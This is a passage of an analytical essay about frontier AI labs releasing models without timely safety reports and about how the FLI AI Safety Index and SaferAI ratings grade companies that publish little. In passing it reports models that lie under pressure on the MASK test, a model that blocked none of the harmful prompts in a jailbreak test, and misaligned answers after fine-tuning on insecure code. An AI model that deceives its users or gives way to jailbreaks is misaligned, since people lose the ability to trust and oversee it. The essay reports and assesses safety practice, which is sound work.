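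Outsiders soon caught xAI in a different failure, which they could not have done without the card and the new safety framework published with it. The framework allowed xAI to release a model only if it gave dishonest answers to fewer than half the questions on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Grok 4 scored 43%. The company's next model, Grok Code Fast 1, scored 71.9% according to its own card, and xAI released it anyway. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* credits AI Lab Watch with pointing out the violation.

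### Grok 4.5

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and the AI business now trades as SpaceXAI. It launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, again without a system card. This omission was more informative than the one in 2025 because the company had since published cards for several models, most recently xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) in April.

The criticism was also more careful this time. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by failing to publish a transparency report with Grok 4.5. That complaint is about documentation and would hold even if SpaceXAI had tested the model thoroughly. Hiscott and colleagues relayed the argument in a newsletter that Hendrycks co-wrote. The software engineer Addy Osmani praised the model's engineering but wanted SpaceXAI to publish details of its safeguards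 and governance.

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after launch, and gives no reason for the delay. It covers biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, jailbreaks, self-harm and honesty. SpaceXAI states that the results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it notes otherwise, a point many cards leave vague.

Once again the card has no test dates, but some of the testing may have happened after launch. SpaceXAI ran rival models through its own test of AI research tasks, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which only trusted partners could use until the day after Grok 4.5 came out. Unless SpaceXAI was one of those partners, it tested Sol after launching Grok 4.5. That test only compared useful abilities, and SpaceXAI may have finished the biology and cyber tests weeks earlier.

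The card raises more doubts about the quality of the tests than about whether they took place. Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and SpaceXAI described its knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry as "solid but sub-threshold", without giving the threshold. Grok 4 had scored 60% on the text questions a year earlier, when the company called biology its highest concern. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 58%, and Anthropic, which also had results from longer tasks, treated that model as if it had crossed the threshold. The versions of the test differ, and SpaceXAI may have good reasons for its verdict, but readers can't check it without knowing the threshold SpaceXAI used.

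On 20 July SpaceXAI revised the card, and one change shows how much a score can depend on how the model is tested. The first version gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 0.0% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software vulnerabilities, because the model had refused every task. SpaceXAI had tested Grok 4.5 without its usual safeguards and reported 80.4%. The revised version used other developers' own figures, taken without safeguards where possible, and Opus 4.8's score rose to 78.1%. The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. It lists Opus 4.8 at 40.7% and Grok 4.5 at 38.4% on both a database test and an unrelated web search test. The first version had reported about 85% for both models on the search test.

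Grok 4.5 therefore belongs in the "tests run, public report" cell from 14 July, and probably in "tests run, no public report" for the six days before. SpaceXAI published the next model's card on time. *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is dated 12 August, the day SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release. Five days later the company corrected several of the card's results, including those for hacking, self-harm and honesty, evidently because it hadn't had enough time to check them before publication.

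### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and described it as its most intelligent model, but published no model card. Critics mostly accused Google of breaking its public commitments on reporting, and did not claim it had skipped its tests.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card once the model became generally available. She said Google had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming. The experimental label is a poor reason to withhold a report, because Google opened the model to free users within days and the label would make no difference to someone seeking help with a weapon.

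Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and outside experts told TechCrunch that it had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its promises. It did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for testing dangerous capabilities. Google added results on those capabilities in later versions of the card.

The dispute continued after Google published the card. In August 2025, sixty members of the UK Parliament accused Google of violating the commitments it had made in Seoul, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK. They wrote that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told *Time* that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous safety checks, including by the UK AI Security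 Institute.

The lawmakers objected to late and thin disclosure, and Google largely defended its testing. Both had a point, but even if everything in Google's reply is true, the lawmakers' complaint about the three weeks without a card still stands. On this evidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro belongs in "tests run, no public report" at launch and in "tests run, public report" afterwards, although we have only Google's word that it tested the model before 25 March.

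### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI had two lapses in the same spring, with different explanations. On 2 February 2025 it launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, for subscribers to its most expensive plan. It did not publish a system card for the agent at launch. The agent ran on a version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet fully released, so the public had no system card for the underlying model either.

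This gap raised less suspicion about testing than Grok 4's did. Marks, while criticising xAI, accepted that OpenAI tested its models before deployment. OpenAI published the card on 25 February, 23 days after launch, as it prepared to offer the agent to more subscribers. In it, the company said it had done safety testing, evaluations under its safety framework and governance reviews before releasing Deep Research to the first group.

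OpenAI rated the agent a "medium" risk for cyberattacks, the first time it had given one of its models that rating, and warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. Subscribers had already been using the agent for three weeks when OpenAI published these findings. Of the six cases, this is the clearest example of a lab testing first and reporting late. The delay mattered because other researchers and governments would have wanted to know about the biology results at once.

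OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only to software developers. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, responded that system cards are the industry's main tool for describing a company's safety testing. OpenAI's position fits the 2023 White House commitments, which exempted weaker models, but it also gives companies an incentive to understate a model's capabilities when a report is due.

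Outside researchers soon found possible problems with GPT-4.1. Owain Evans, an AI researcher at Oxford, reported that after further training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o. The security company SplxAI found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and allowed misuse more often than GPT-4o. These findings make a safety report look more useful, but they don't show whether OpenAI had already seen the same behaviour in its own tests.

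On 14 May, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and launched a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The page included the model's results for refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, avoiding false statements and following the right instructions when instructions conflict. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 offered no new ways to interact with it and was no more intelligent than o3, so it raised different safety considerations from a frontier model.

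That is a sensible argument for a shorter report, if o3's tests were good. But the hub had no dangerous capability results for GPT-4.1, so the model belongs in two cells. OpenAI ran tests on refusals and jailbreaks and published the results a month late. It published no results on biological and cyber capabilities, and what it did publish about GPT-4.1 doesn't show whether it ran new tests or relied on o3's results.

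### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with open weights, so anyone could download the model and run it without DeepSeek's involvement. The accompanying technical paper described how DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason. The paper mentioned safety training in passing, because that training had made the model refuse some harmless factual questions in Chinese, but it included no evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

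Because R1 was open, outsiders tested it themselves. Researchers at the network company Cisco tried fifty harmful prompts from a public test set, and R1 blocked none of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a podcast interview that R1 had done worse than any other model in Anthropic's test of whether models would produce rare information about biological weapons. Both results are strong evidence of weak safeguards. They don't show whether DeepSeek had looked for such problems, since a company can find a weakness and release the model anyway.

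DeepSeek did not respond with a system card. In September 2025, almost eight months after R1's release, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper that included a safety assessment in its supplementary material. DeepSeek reported results on public safety tests and jailbreaks, and judged the model's own safety to be moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and better with DeepSeek's external filter running. The filter protects people who use DeepSeek's own service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

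The assessment mostly measures whether R1 refuses harmful requests, so it cannot replace dangerous capability evaluations. The *South China Morning Post* later reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for "frontier risks", including their ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published the results, and the newspaper could not establish which models the company had tested or when.

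If the report is right, DeepSeek has at times run safety tests without publishing the results. It may not have done so for R1 in January 2025, because it might have started such tests only after R1 made it famous. A late public report now covers R1's refusals. For R1's dangerous capabilities, the evidence doesn't strongly indicate whether DeepSeek ran unpublished tests or none.

### How the disputes ended

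| Model | Released | First safety results | Did the lab run dangerous capability tests? | Were they before release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | September 2025, about 8 months later | Unknown; one anonymous report about unnamed DeepSeek models | Unknown |
| Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025, 23 days later | Yes | Yes, according to OpenAI's card |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025, 22 days later | Yes | Probably; Google vouches for its testing |
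| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 May 2025, 30 days later | Unknown; OpenAI published other safety tests | Unknown |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025, 42 days later | Yes | Probably; an adviser vouches for it |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026, 6 days later | Yes | Probably; the card gives no dates |

In four of the six cases, later publications showed that the lab had run dangerous capability tests at some point. The other two, GPT-4.1 and R1, remain unresolved, so no case has shown that a lab ran no tests. Whether the tests came before release is harder to establish. Only the Deep Research card answers this directly, and the evidence there is OpenAI's own statement.

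In all four cases the lab turned out to have tested its model, but this is limited evidence for trusting silent labs because the sample is biased towards labs that tested. A lab that tested can publish its results at any time, while outsiders would learn that a lab hadn't tested only from a confession, a leak or an investigation.

To use invented numbers, suppose developers release 100 models without a safety report, having tested half of them. If 60% of the tested models later get a report, 30 cases are resolved as "tested". If outsiders expose 4% of the untested models, 2 cases are resolved as "not tested". An observer who counted only the resolved cases would conclude that developers had tested 30 of 32 models, or 94%, when they had tested 50%.

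Criticism may also have changed the outcomes. A criticized lab has a reason to run tests it had skipped and then publish the results without dates. Its model card would look much like Grok 4's, and the table would list the lab as having tested.

The six cases are also well known and involve closely watched companies. Nolan notes that xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publicly disclosing safety tests, and those models caused no comparable argument. Smaller developers get even less attention. Nobody presses them to say whether they tested, so they can stay silent indefinitely, and the share that tested could be much lower than in these six cases.

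This objection applies less to the delays, at least for large companies under public pressure. Five of the six models had some published safety results within six weeks. For such a company, a card still missing after two months is considerably more suspicious than one missing on launch day.

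## How does the FLI AI Safety Index treat missing evidence?

Few people have time to follow individual releases this closely, so many rely on scorecards that grade the companies. One of the most widely reported is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. FLI has published four editions of the index since November 2024. The latest came out in July 2026, and FLI's home page still listed it as current in early December.

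In that edition xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing overall grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the three came from the United States, China and Europe, and FLI concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. But a company can get an F in this index because it behaved badly or because FLI found almost nothing about it. FLI based DeepSeek's and Mistral's grades on testing almost entirely on what the companies did not publish.

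### How FLI turns evidence into grades

FLI graded nine companies on 37 indicators, each covering one practice or outcome, such as paying outsiders to find flaws in the company's models. The indicators fall into six domains: Risk Assessment (6 indicators), Current Harms (9), Safety Frameworks (4), Existential Safety (4), Governance and Accountability (4), and Information Sharing (10).

FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it was public, including system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of outside benchmarks. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on subjects that companies seldom discuss in public, such as whistleblower protection and dealings with external evaluators. Five companies answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, in xAI's case for the first time since the first edition.

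FLI staff sent the evidence to seven outside experts in grading sheets with a column for each company. The reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded only the domains that matched their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and did not grade the indicators separately. FLI set no weights within a domain, so one reviewer could base a Risk Assessment grade mainly on biological tests and another could give more weight to external testing.

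FLI then converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain's score, and averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk Assessment grade | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
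| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Z.ai, a Chinese developer, beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Careful companies may be more willing to answer surveys, and the answers give reviewers more to reward. Both effects probably contribute, but nine companies are too few to separate them.

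### One indicator, from definition to grade

The first indicator under Risk Assessment, "Dangerous Capability Evaluations", is defined by FLI as whether companies systematically test for dangerous capabilities before they deploy frontier models. FLI warns that firms that fail to test add to unmanaged risk. The indicator is about what companies do, but FLI's evidence for it is model cards that describe the methods and results, which show what companies disclose. Using disclosure as evidence of testing does little harm when a company publishes a detailed card, but it matters a great deal when a company publishes none.

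FLI picked one leading model from each company and sorted the evidence into five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming and misalignment, and manipulation. Anthropic's biology entry, for Claude Opus 4.7, lists five kinds of test, including attempts by experts to plan attacks and the design of DNA that evades screening. It also covers which versions Anthropic tested and why it decided the model needed strong protections. The entries for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 are "Not Mentioned" in all five areas.

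"Not Mentioned" accurately describes the documents, but it would be just as accurate for a lab that ran tests and didn't publish the results. The grades don't separate these cases from missing testing, because reviewers must grade every firm and FLI's scale has no grade for insufficient evidence. In this domain, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations, a C means partial assessments, a D means fragmented ones, and an F means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled". A reviewer who can't tell whether DeepSeek ran any tests may write that in the comments, but comments don't count toward the average.

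A generous reader could take "no credible assessment" to mean that the company has not shown one. "Serious harm uncontrolled" is harder to read that way because it describes the state of the company's safeguards.

Companies near the top have gaps too, but a single blank entry has little effect on a company's assessment when the rest of its column is full. OpenAI and Meta are both "Not Mentioned" under manipulation. In its findings, FLI refers to Meta's "omission" of manipulation evaluations, although another entry in the same grading sheet records that Meta had assessed its model's skill at social engineering, a form of manipulation. Two reviewers still praised OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks.

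FLI also had to decide what counts as a safety test. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5 model scored 43.2% on CyberGym, the hacking test that SpaceXAI later used for Grok 4.5. FLI recorded the score but set it aside as unrelated to risk assessment, although it listed CyberGym among Anthropic's cyber evaluations. One reason to treat the two differently is that Anthropic used its score to judge how dangerous the model was, while Z.ai seems to have presented its score as a measure of ability. A company can run a hacking benchmark without considering the danger. But Z.ai had still measured a dangerous capability, which readers can't tell from its F.

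The table below condenses FLI's entries for the five companies with the lowest Risk Assessment grades.

| Indicator | xAI | DeepSeek | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Tests in several areas, none on AI research | Not mentioned | Safety evaluations without details; one cyber score | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Elicitation | Some tests without safeguards | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
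| Human uplift trials | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Independent review of evaluations | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| External testing before release | Not specified | No public mention | None commissioned | No public mention | No public mention |
| Bug bounties | For ordinary security flaws, not model behaviour | None found | None found | None found | None found |
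| **Domain grade** | **D-** | **F** | **F** | **F** | **F** |

Missing evidence is more informative for some of these indicators than for others. The elicitation indicator measures how clearly a company explains its methods, so a company that explains nothing deserves a low score. The lack of a published bug bounty is also fairly informative, because a company that wants strangers to report flaws usually has to tell them so. Even Anthropic, which runs its bounty privately, discloses that it exists. The other four indicators concern what a company did before release, and DeepSeek could have done some of that work without disclosing it.

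xAI's D- shows how much a weak report is worth. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in its testing, but xAI had at least published scores for Grok 4.1, and that lifted it above four companies that had published almost nothing.

### A company that said no and a company that said nothing

Z.ai told FLI in the survey that it had commissioned no external testing before releasing GLM-5. The corresponding entry for DeepSeek is "No public mention", so FLI does not know whether outsiders tested DeepSeek's model. Both companies received an F for the domain.

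The comparison is imperfect because reviewers graded the whole domain and may have given this indicator little weight. Some may have credited Z.ai for its candour but marked it down for something else. But anyone who looks only at the scorecard will see the same grade whether a practice is known to be missing or nobody outside the company knows if it exists.

Z.ai may also have received its F despite running safety tests. FLI recorded that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that went through its final round of safety evaluations, but gave no details of those evaluations. If that is right, Z.ai ran internal safety tests of some kind and commissioned none from outside.

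This gives companies little reason to be candid. Z.ai admitted that it had skipped external testing, DeepSeek made no such admission, and both got the lowest possible grade. A lab that has also skipped external testing might still gain something by answering the next survey, because participation is one of ten indicators in Information Sharing.

On the other hand, grading silence harshly does encourage labs that have tested to publish, even when an F is an unreliable description of what a lab did. In Dye's model, labs with bad results can protect themselves by staying silent, but this doesn't work if a scorecard gives every silent lab an F. A lab with even mediocre tests can then improve its grade by reporting them, as xAI's D- suggests.

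### The uplift trials

FLI is most open about treating "not mentioned" as "not done" when it assesses human uplift trials. These controlled experiments compare how well people perform a dangerous task, or a safe substitute, with and without help from a model. They are among the best evidence of real danger because a model can do well on written questions and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory.

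FLI states in its findings that no company conducts uplift trials for the models FLI selected. One reviewer called this "a big threat vector". But eight of the nine entries record only that the company did not mention a trial. The exception is Anthropic, which described the kinds of biological evaluation it used for Claude Opus 4.7, and uplift trials were not among them.

FLI's conclusion is probably still right for OpenAI and Google, because both have reported such trials before. OpenAI described one for GPT-5 and has not mentioned any since. An outside laboratory, Panoplia Laboratories, ran a trial of whether AI models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work. Labs that have publicised these expensive studies would probably publicise a new one, so their silence about a newer model is good evidence that there was none. This reasoning is weaker for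 xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, unless they too would normally publish a trial. A better argument for these companies is that a trial is expensive, since it needs many participants and a good deal of expert time, and a company that reports no cheap tests is unlikely to have run an expensive one.

A missing trial isn't always negligence either. Anthropic had run two trials for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Opus 4.7. Its exemption for models that don't advance the frontier may also have applied, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic already had. These would be poor reasons to skip a trial if Opus 4.7 had gained a dangerous skill that the older models lacked, but a lab that has tested earlier models differs from one that has never tested any.

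The definition of the uplift indicator also affects which studies count. Google ran a controlled study with human participants on whether Gemini could manipulate people's beliefs. FLI lists it under manipulation, but it falls outside the uplift indicator because it measured the model's effect on its targets, not how much the model would help an attacker.

### How FLI defends the method

FLI acknowledges in its list of limitations that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It addresses this mainly through its survey and its choice of indicators.

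The survey has filled some gaps. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could also consider what Meta and Google DeepMind had shared through the survey or in related policies. Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's announcement of the previous edition. Five companies also participated in 2026.

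The survey helps much less with dangerous capability tests. It has sections on whistleblowing, external testing, internal use of models, and general safety practices and teams, but none devoted to the company's own capability tests. Z.ai answered the survey, but its biology entry still has no details. FLI also publishes the answers in full, so the survey doesn't help a company that would share its results only in confidence.

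FLI also says it chose indicators where it could find meaningful differences between companies. It left out spending on security for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, because companies rarely reveal it. This is sensible when nearly every company is silent, but it does not help when four companies publish and five don't, because the indicator stays in and the silent companies look worse. FLI has not followed the principle strictly. It kept an indicator for independent review of safety evaluations even though all nine companies are "Not Mentioned" on it, perhaps to press companies to arrange such reviews.

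FLI gives silent companies the benefit of the doubt on one indicator under Current Harms, which covers whether outsiders could remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or releasing its weights, FLI assumes that the public can't fine-tune the model or download its weights. This is reasonable because a company can't secretly offer its weights for public download. The lack of a public record is therefore strong evidence here, as it can be under the American rule on business records.

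The reviewers disagreed about how to treat absent evidence when they graded governance. FLI reports that the assessment of the lower-ranked companies depended largely on such evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. FLI's view was that the lack of such reports doesn't demonstrate accountability, though it isn't a documented failure. All three companies received an F for governance. Alibaba received a D-, although FLI cites a documented case in which it retaliated against an employee who had reported a sexual assault. Other parts of the governance domain may explain Alibaba's higher grade, but a company with a known failure can get a higher grade than companies about which little is known.

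FLI also can't check what companies do publish, so it has to assume that official reports are true. It could therefore make the opposite mistake and credit a lab for tests the lab never ran.

The sheet omitted some relevant evidence. FLI graded xAI's risk assessment on the November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, well before the deadline. DeepSeek's entries also leave out the *South China Morning Post*'s anonymously sourced report of private testing. FLI had some reason to be cautious, but "one unconfirmed report of private testing" would have been more informative for reviewers than "Not Mentioned".

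FLI took more care over differences between countries, giving reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by American and European habits of voluntary publication. The guide explains that these companies have duties to regulators, which they may carry out without the public ever seeing. However, FLI found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier risks.

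### How much the missing evidence costs a company

Each domain counts for one sixth of the overall score. Suppose DeepSeek had tested V4 reasonably well and published enough to earn a C, worth 2.0, for Risk Assessment. If its present score in that domain is 0, the C would raise its overall score by about 0.33 (2.0 ÷ 6), from 0.47 to about 0.80. DeepSeek would rise from an F to a D- and overtake xAI but stay behind Alibaba.

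The gain might be smaller, because an F doesn't always mean a score of 0. FLI seems to round down when it converts averages into letters. For example, Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+, although a B- starts at 2.7. An F can therefore stand for any average below 0.7, where D- begins. DeepSeek's overall score of 0.47 means its six domain scores add up to about 2.82. Its two D- grades contribute less than 2.0 of that, so its four Fs must contribute more than 0.8. At least one reviewer must therefore have given DeepSeek better than an F in one of those four domains. If its Risk Assessment score was already just under 0.7, a C would raise the overall score only to about 0.69.

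A C in this domain would add at most the same 0.33 to Mistral's score, which would still be a failing grade at about 0.66. Even an A+ for Risk Assessment would raise DeepSeek to at most about 1.19, a D. Missing evidence about testing can make the difference between an F and a D- for a company at the bottom, but it doesn't by itself explain why these companies rank so far below Anthropic.

Missing documents lower the grades in other domains too, with varying justification:

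- **Safety Frameworks.** DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have published no framework, and received F, D-, D- and F. The domain grades published frameworks, using indicators from the nonprofit SaferAI, so a missing document is a fair reason for a low grade. Reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba a little credit for having dedicated safety teams.
- **Existential Safety.** Six companies received an F. For five of them, reviewers found little evidence of engagement with the subject or little credible strategy. A company could have a strategy that it keeps to itself, but the domain also covers published research and support for outside researchers, which would be hard to hide.
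- **Governance and Accountability.** A company may have good internal channels for complaints that it has never described in public. Here, as in Risk Assessment, an outsider can easily mistake missing documentation for missing practice.
- **Information Sharing.** This domain measures disclosure itself, so silence should lower the grade.

A secretive company therefore loses points several times for the same habit, even if a single policy explains everything it leaves unpublished. The index does not adjust for this. If DeepSeek had a C in all four domains where it received an F, its overall score would be about 1.6, ahead of Meta's 1.32. This assumption is deliberately generous, since DeepSeek has published no safety framework, but it shows how much the ranking depends on what companies choose to publish.

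Much of the evidence in the Current Harms domain comes from outsiders who test the models themselves. Alibaba's model had the highest average of the eight that FLI listed for HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of resistance to harmful requests and other unsafe behaviour. Z.ai's came first on a related Stanford benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Both companies received a C- for the domain, although both had an F for Risk Assessment. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received higher grades for Current Harms. DeepSeek received a D- and Mistral an F, and both had poor benchmark results. Reviewers could therefore distinguish between companies that publish little once they had evidence that did not depend on the companies' own reports, although this evidence does not show whether the companies ran dangerous capability tests.

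### Why the silent companies' grades fell

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave DeepSeek an overall score of 1.02, a D, in December 2025. Seven months later, DeepSeek's score had fallen to 0.47. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), the institute's two-page summary of the December edition, lists the grades for each domain. No company failed Risk Assessment in that edition.

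| Company | Risk Assessment, Winter 2025 | Risk Assessment, Summer 2026 | Change in grade steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | Down 2 |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | Down 2 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | None |
| Meta | D | D+ | Up 1 |
| xAI | D | D- | Down 1 |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | Down 3 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | Down 2 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | Down 2 |

The evidence must have changed somewhat, because FLI was judging newer models. DeepSeek released V4 only after 11 April 2026, so the Winter reviewers graded an earlier model. They may have given DeepSeek credit for the safety assessment of R1 that *Nature* published in September 2025. If so, the company lost that credit when it released V4 without a similar assessment.

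The reviewers may also have become stricter. Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish long, detailed cards, fell two steps, as did DeepSeek and Alibaba. If reviewers graded everyone about two steps lower, that would explain most of the drops, even if the companies that publish little had not changed what they published. FLI kept the same number of Risk Assessment indicators and most of the panel, although one reviewer, Robert Trager, was new. FLI's findings for the domain don't explain the drops, and because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check whether the same reviewer marked similar evidence lower the second time.

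Risk Assessment accounts for at most 0.22 of the 0.55 points that DeepSeek lost overall. The rest came mainly from lower grades in Current Harms, Governance and Information Sharing. DeepSeek's drop from D to F for Risk Assessment is therefore weak evidence that it tested V4 less than its earlier models.

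## How do SaferAI's ratings treat missing evidence?

FLI took the indicators for its Safety Frameworks grades from SaferAI, a nonprofit based in France that also publishes its own ratings. These ratings are much narrower than FLI's index because SaferAI's raters read only a company's safety framework. A company writes that document before it knows how dangerous its next models will be. It can promise tests there, but the framework is unlikely to contain evidence that the company ran them.

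*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment (security and safeguards), and governance. Within a group, some criteria count for more than others.

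SaferAI scores each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A score of 0% means the company's framework does not mention the subject, and 100% means it meets the highest standard. A hedged promise, such as "we may consider", scores lower than a firm one. The last column below gives the scores for one criterion, whether the company has promised to share its evaluation results.

| Company | Overall score | Promise to share evaluation results |
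|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 50% |

The median overall score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, since AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop such practices. But a company that matched the best score any of the 12 received on every criterion would reach 54%, so much of what is missing from these frameworks is something that at least one competitor has managed to publish. (SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that came third, and the paper discloses this.)

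Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* reported an earlier round of these ratings in July 2025. SaferAI has since rescored xAI and Google DeepMind, which both revised their frameworks. The scores above do not cover the version of Anthropic's framework released in February 2026, which dropped the company's promise to pause development unilaterally.

### How silence about test results scores

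To get full marks for sharing evaluation results, a company would have to promise to tell the authorities promptly if a model crossed a risk threshold, and to publish all its assessments of its models' capabilities and safeguards, under criteria set in advance.

xAI's framework of August 2025 lists the results of several named benchmarks among the information that the company might share with each major release. But xAI introduced the list with the words "we may publish", and it wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. SaferAI's raters called the description thorough and gave it 25%, because the wording leaves xAI free to share nothing.

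Magic, which builds AI models for writing code, received 0%. The raters found no promise to publish results or to notify the authorities, and wrote "No relevant quotes found" where they would normally quote the framework. This zero is well founded because the raters had the whole document and could establish that the promise was missing, as with the unfiled documents in *People v. Love*. Concluding that Magic keeps its results to itself would require a further inference, and concluding that it has no results would require a much larger one.

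A company's score doesn't depend on what it does after publishing its framework. The model cards xAI has published since August 2025 don't raise its score of 25%, and the score wouldn't fall if xAI stopped publishing them.

The criterion also counts for only about 1.1% of the overall score (0.85 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25). It makes up 85% of a subgroup, which is 10% of one half of a main group, and each of the four main groups is worth 25% of the total. If Magic promised everything SaferAI asks for under this criterion, its overall score would rise from 11% to about 12%. FLI gives information sharing far more weight.

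SaferAI's scores depend on fine judgements about wording. Google DeepMind received 50% for sharing results and xAI received 25%, although Google DeepMind did not promise to publish its results. It wrote that it would "aim to" inform governments if a model reached a dangerous capability level and posed a serious unmitigated risk. On a separate criterion, whether a company reports its risks to the public, xAI received 75% and Google DeepMind 25%. The raters gave nearly the same reason for both scores, that the company's framework states which risks or capabilities it covers. xAI did describe the dangers more plainly, but that doesn't seem enough to justify a 50-point gap.

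Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree with some of their scores. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, with quotations, so anyone can find and dispute a doubtful one. Readers can't do this with FLI's confidential grades.

### Why SaferAI stopped counting system cards

For the first edition, in October 2024, SaferAI's raters instead used every public document they could find, including system cards and research papers. They graded companies out of 5, and SaferAI's post *Towards quantitative AI risk management* reported that every company was still far from "strong" risk management, which required a grade above 4.

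Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for narrowing the ratings to frameworks. A framework is a formal commitment to continue a practice, while a system card or paper may describe something the company did only once. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favour larger companies. System cards also vary in depth, even between models from the same company, which makes them hard to score consistently.

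Their example of the first problem is a 2022 paper in which Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, where testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic may or may not still do this. The framework that SaferAI assessed doesn't mention such a process, so Anthropic received 0% on the criterion for having an internal one, which is worth 3.5% of the total. If SaferAI had given Anthropic half marks for the 2022 work, its overall score would have risen from 34% to about 36%.

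SaferAI was right not to rely on a paper that old, but the same objection doesn't apply to a system card that describes tests on a company's newest model. SaferAI could have set an age limit on the documents it accepted. By excluding all system cards, it made the ratings more consistent but gave up the best public evidence of whether companies test their models. The change benefits companies that publish little in one respect, because SaferAI no longer lowers a company's rating for a missing card.

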